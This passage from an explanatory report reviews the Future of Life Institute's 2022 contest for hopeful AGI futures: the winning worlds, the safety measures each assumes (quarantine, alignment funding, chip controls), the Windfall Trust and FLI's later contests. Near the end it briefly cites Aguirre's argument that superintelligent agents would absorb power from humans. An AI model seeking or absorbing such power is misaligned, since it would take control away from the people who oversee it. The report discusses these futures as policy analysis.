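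Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt and Nicol Ogston wrote *Crossing Points*. Most of them study how people use computers, and they were interested in who gets left out when engineers design a technology. In one of their stories, an Indonesian grandfather complains that his advanced AI healthcare tool still doesn't understand his dialect. A popular AI tutor began as a corporate training system, and activists took it over after the company failed. In this world, AGIs are rare because they need so much computing power. Governments and companies consult them as oracles, for instance to predict the effects of a policy, and a UN consortium regulates them. Hanschke told the Future of Life Institute that she could not imagine designers ever finishing the work of inclusion, because people's needs and ideas keep changing.

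*Digital Nations*, written in Kenya by Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande, has by far the most AGIs, with over 1,000 by 2045. These "digital persons" run on a new kind of computer that copies the structure of the human brain, and humans raise them in digital nurseries, much like children. Some of them start countries without territory, which people can join from anywhere. Tonga becomes the first digital nation after rising seas drive most Tongans abroad. Less than a year after FLI announced the winners, the island state of Tuvalu declared in real life that it would become the first digital nation. The team didn't know of the plan until FLI told them.

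| World | AGIs in 2045 | Who controls them | What keeps them safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *To Light* | One | Humanity, which has partly merged with it | Inspection before release, then a joint alignment project |
| *Core Central* | One, with many semi-independent parts | Mostly itself, with a UN agency as a check | Heavy alignment funding from the late 2020s |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | Several, the strongest in secure laboratories | The international Alignment Project | Capacity limits and control of chips |
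| *Crossing Points* | A few | Governments and companies | High cost and UN regulation |
| *Digital Nations* | Over 1,000 | Themselves, with rights like those of humans | A caring upbringing and built-in limits |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | One | DeepMind | Quarantine |
| Rapple's world | One | Itself | Its goodwill |

### Did the winners play on easy mode?

Kokotajlo had worried that writers would reach their happy endings by assuming convenient facts that nobody can choose. *Crossing Points* does this by making AGI too expensive to spread. *Digital Nations* relies on more luck. In its story, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, stalls soon after 2022, and AGI comes from the gentler digital persons instead. In reality, deep learning had not stalled by late 2026. Wagner (2023), in *FLI podcast series Imagine A World*, praised the team for thinking about how to prevent runaway growth. Digital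 persons might, for example, dislike improving themselves or have a maximum processing speed. The plot needs such limits because even human-level AGI built by today's methods might make the economy grow explosively.

These two teams were much less optimistic about society. In *Crossing Points*, human nature barely changes, and countries that still want to fight do so in a virtual arena. In *Digital Nations*, progress on the climate is slow and uneven, and inequality hardly improves until the digital persons suggest new approaches. Both teams put effort into problems that people already argue about, but relied largely on the price of hardware or on good parenting to solve alignment.

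*Core Central* has a more deliberate cause, a vast increase in alignment funding, which people could bring about. But the team still had to assume that the research would succeed in about a decade. Vassar also needed slow progress, which he attributed to high computing costs and to politics that kept AGI research underfunded. He didn't claim that this was likely to be enough, and he called his world very unstable because someone would eventually need a better solution than quarantine.

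The characters in *To Light* face a much harder technical problem, because AI is dangerous by default and may appear suddenly. Their luck is mostly political. The alliance holds a convention to decide how to combine the wishes of everyone on Earth, and the delegates agree on a method after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass admitted that he "never stopped laughing" when he reread that line, but he had written it that way because he didn't want to publish a self-fulfilling prophecy of endless conflict.

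*Peace Through Prophecy* also depends on political luck. A paperwork campaign sets off a worldwide improvement in government, the great military scare ends in talks, and the powers centralise AI research a few years before anyone discovers a superhuman design. Wagner acknowledged that humanity "lucks out" in the story and did not expect the same in reality, where reforms like futarchy would need deliberate support. The team was less optimistic about alignment, which remains unsolved in the story's 2045. Wagner thought the odds might be against even a cooperating world.

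By Kokotajlo's standard, relying on political luck is a smaller fault than relying on technical luck, because people can work towards even a very unlikely treaty but can't decide whether AGI will need a giant data centre. This standard favours *To Light*, whose characters avoid disaster by building and using a tool. *Peace Through Prophecy* does less well because its chain of reforms starts with an accident, although people could try to bring about each reform on purpose.

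Both authors published their doubts separately from the stories. Yass kept some of the worst risks for his appendix because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in material meant for the public. Wagner warned in a forum post that nobody should cite any of the contest's worlds as proof that alignment "will work itself out in the end".

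## What FLI and Yelizarova did after the contest

FLI announced the winners in July 2022. In September 2023 it launched *Imagine A World*, a podcast series about winning worlds, hosted by Guillaume Riesen. It released eight episodes: two on 5 September, then one a week until 17 October. In each, Riesen talked for about an hour with one or two of a world's creators. The series covered every world that won a first, second or third prize, including *AI for the People*, a third-prize winner in which AI lets humans communicate with other animals.

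FLI wanted listeners to decide after hearing about each world whether they would like to live there, and to think about what they would change if the answer was no. It said that it endorsed none of the ideas and hoped to "grow the conversation about what futures people get excited about". This fits Yelizarova's description of the contest as a way to collect suggestions. But FLI told listeners to ask themselves the question, so most of the answers probably never reached anyone, whereas the public vote on the finalists was designed to pass opinions on to the judges.

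The interviews were most useful when creators admitted doubts about their own worlds, as Burden did about totalitarianism in *Core Central*. Their audience is hard to estimate because Apple Podcasts lists the episodes without audience figures, and any one service's count would miss listeners on the others.

### The Futures program and the windfall clause

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists Yelizarova as a project manager. In 2022, FLI created a Futures program under Emilia Javorsky. The program's staff use storytelling, worldbuilding and forecasting to explore possible futures, then look for the policies and institutions needed to reach the good ones. This is close to Aguirre's method of working backwards from a chosen future. Within the program, Yelizarova worked on scenario planning, institutional design and the economic effects of AGI.

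The Windfall Trust, her main project, started from a 2020 proposal. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggested that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. The threshold usually mentioned is an annual profit of about 1% of world output, or roughly $1.1 trillion today.

Most companies will never reach the threshold, so the promise will probably never cost them anything. That should make it easier to persuade them to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what a company would do once it had a trillion dollars to lose.

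The Windfall Trust was meant to receive the money. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and entitle everyone on Earth to a share. The trust would distribute its income to the most economically vulnerable people first, then build up to a minimum income for everyone.

A rough calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose a company just over the threshold gave the trust about $110 billion, a tenth of its profit, and the trust paid it all out in one year. Eight billion people would get about $14 each. If the trust paid only the poorest tenth, they would get nearly $140 each, and someone living on two dollars a day would have almost a fifth more to live on that year. A fund that invested the donation and spent only the income would pay much less at first.

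### What the Trust had not solved

Yelizarova gave talks on the plan at the Foresight Institute. The summary of one, the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, says that FLI was still trying to answer the legal questions and work out how to govern the trust and distribute its money. The notes for another, also called the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, name five legal forms that needed more research:

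- a Swiss association, which is flexible and easy to prototype;
- a Guernsey trust;
- a Gibraltar company limited by guarantee;
- a Singapore company limited by guarantee;
- a waqf, an Islamic endowment that permanently sets assets aside for a charitable purpose.

The difficulty was choosing a structure that would still work in a world nobody can predict. The estimated cost in the notes is around 100,000, excluding money for the fund itself and assuming that lawyers worked for free. A prototype would take a year and a more sophisticated version more than five. According to the notes, the trust would provide a way to distribute a global basic income even if no company ever reached the threshold. That is a good reason to start early, but the trust would then need another source of money, and the only one in the notes is philanthropy.

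In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Trust, Yelizarova discusses how to make the payments secure. Alaska pays each resident an annual dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but the state can reduce or suspend it in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Yelizarova wants people to have similarly formal, durable claims on a global fund. She calls this one of the key challenges, and it is hard because no world legislature or court exists to enforce such claims.

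She also warns that handing out shares is not enough. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state-owned companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, partly because the government ran large campaigns to explain it.

Yelizarova no longer thought the original windfall clause was enough. Companies can hide profits, shift them elsewhere or reinvest them, and so put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. She considers three other ways to raise the money and points out problems with each:

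- A public fund could own shares in the companies likely to benefit. This gives it a firmer legal claim than a pledge, but it would have to buy early and guess where the value will end up.
- AI providers could require companies that automate much of their workforce to pay into the fund in exchange for access to advanced AI. This would work only if the providers acted together and their customers complied.
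- Governments could tax capital income or the gains from AI and send part of the revenue abroad. They would find this hard to coordinate.

She answers the political difficulty by arguing that crises make new institutions possible. Modern welfare systems followed the upheaval of industrialisation, and 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in 1944 to design an economic order after depression and war. She wants a draft ready before the next crisis. This is sensible, but her examples support preparation in general better than they support a global dividend. Welfare states mainly look after their own residents, and the institutions founded at Bretton Woods lend to governments, so neither pays a regular income to individuals all over the world.

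Yelizarova's essay resembles the contest in that it specifies one future, in which a few companies and countries capture most of the gains from AI, says that this is not a forecast, and asks what institution people would need there. *To Light* also gives everyone a share of humanity's resources. But FLI's description of the Trust does not mention the contest, and the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection because the windfall clause had already been published in 2020.

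### The Trust as a separate organisation

In late 2024, FLI was turning the Trust into an independent non-profit. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces Brown as the Trust's founder and chief executive. He was previously the founding executive director of the Centre for Public Impact in London. The Trust's introduction to Yelizarova's essay calls her "a founding researcher", while an undated FLI biography says that she "currently leads" the initiative. The most likely explanation is that she led the project inside FLI and Brown took charge of the new organisation. Her exact position there in late 2026 is unclear.

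The extent of FLI's financial support for the Trust is unclear. According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI paid for the early research through its own staff, and its executive director sits on the Trust's board. The accounts record $26.7 million in grants to charities that year but do not name the recipients, so they don't show whether the Trust received one.

The Trust's work has also broadened. It calls itself a "policy accelerator" and helps governments prepare for the economic effects of AI. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects policy proposals for problems ranging from sudden job losses to a permanent decline in the value of human labour. The Trust also wants to help develop preparedness plans for individual countries. London Futurists' *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity*, another podcast episode with Brown, links to the Trust's scenarios exercise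 for the UK.

This is far from a fund owned by everyone on Earth, but it gives the Trust something useful to do before any company earns a trillion dollars. Interest in the original question has also spread. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds among the ideas worth studying and piloting.

### Later contests

In 2022, FLI launched another competition about hopeful futures, this time for screenplays. It ran the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, a university program that advises the entertainment industry. Nearly 100 writers submitted work, and Oriana Schwindt won with a television pilot about a murder in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania.

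In 2024 FLI held a different kind of contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, to engage the public with what its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the "profound risks" of superintelligence. The contest ran from May to August and drew over 180 submissions, including videos, games, graphic novels and short stories. FLI awarded $70,000, including a $20,000 top prize for Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a short film set in the writers' room of a show like *Black Mirror*.

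Entrants to *Superintelligence Imagined* had an easier brief in one respect, because they did not have to invent 23 years of history. They could also make things for the general public from the start, whereas a 2022 entry was partly a policy document that someone still had to turn into entertainment. FLI therefore received finished films and games that it could show people immediately.

FLI's next contest, *Keep The Future Human*, offered over $100,000 for digital media that would spread the ideas of an essay of the same name and motivate people to act on them. FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) announced the results. In the essay, FLI co-founder Aguirre argues against building AGI and superintelligence. Entrants in 2022 had to include AGI but could choose almost any route to a good world, while entrants to the later contest worked from the essay's conclusion.

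| Contest | Year | Prize money | What entrants had to make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worldbuilding Contest | 2022 | $100,000 advertised | A hopeful 2045 with AGI |
| *Superintelligence Imagined* | 2024 | $70,000 | Media about the risks of superintelligence |
| *Keep The Future Human* | 2025 | Over $100,000 | Media promoting the essay's ideas |

FLI continued to fund hopeful visions of the future elsewhere. In 2022 it recommended a $1,000,000 grant to the Foresight Institute, which runs the Existential Hope project to connect people and organisations working towards good futures. FLI's *2025 Grants* includes further support to expand the project and create "compelling, actionable visions" with more participants from around the world.

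### Results against FLI's four aims

FLI does not seem to have published a retrospective on the contest. The closest thing is its 2022 annual report, which mostly gives numbers. Besides the totals for teams and countries, the report states that seven youth teams entered with a teacher or parent as mentor and that 18 teams won prizes. FLI also praises the "imaginative solutions to daunting global problems" there, but does not name any of them.

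FLI had hoped the entries would give it ideas for policy, but no policy on record clearly began with one. In 2024 it funded six proposals for global institutions to govern advanced AI, including a "CERN for AI" and a Global AGI Agency. These resemble the joint alignment projects in *To Light* and *Peace Through Prophecy*, but FLI got them by asking researchers for proposals, and people had been suggesting a CERN for AI for years before the contest. FLI also presented Tuvalu's plan to become a digital nation as a sign of how quickly strange ideas can become real, but the plan's likeness to *Digital Nations* was a coincidence.

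There is also little evidence that the contest brought FLI new collaborators. In 2022, FLI recommended a $1,000,000 grant to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where most of the *Core Central* team worked. But FLI already had a connection to the centre, which Jaan Tallinn, a member of FLI's board, had co-founded. Hollywood, Health & Society, an FLI partner, is a better example of the storytellers FLI wanted to meet, though nothing connects that partnership to the contest's entrants. In the podcast notes, FLI invited listeners who wanted to collaborate with the winning teams to write to it, but there is no public information on whether anyone did.

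There is even less evidence that the contest achieved its much larger aim of making people think more positively about the future. The Future of Life Institute names only the podcast and unspecified "other media engagement work" as ways of bringing the winning worlds to life. FLI had once considered a film or magazine story based on one of them, which would be easy to recognise, but none is on record. Even if the podcast were popular, that wouldn't show that it had made listeners more hopeful, since they might have been hopeful already.

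In 2022, FLI had argued that people need to hear what they stand to gain from AI. Its messaging later moved mostly in the opposite direction. In its annual report for 2024, it complained that companies' promises to cure disease and eliminate poverty had served to justify a race to build ever more powerful systems. It gave ten applicants $15,000 each to study what AI might really do for poverty, health, energy and the climate. On its web page for the contest, FLI now also advertises *Control Inversion*, a study by Aguirre. He argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it, the opposite of what happens in *To Light*. The contest probably did not cause this change in messaging. AI had advanced quickly since 2022, and the companies building it were already telling the public about its potential benefits.
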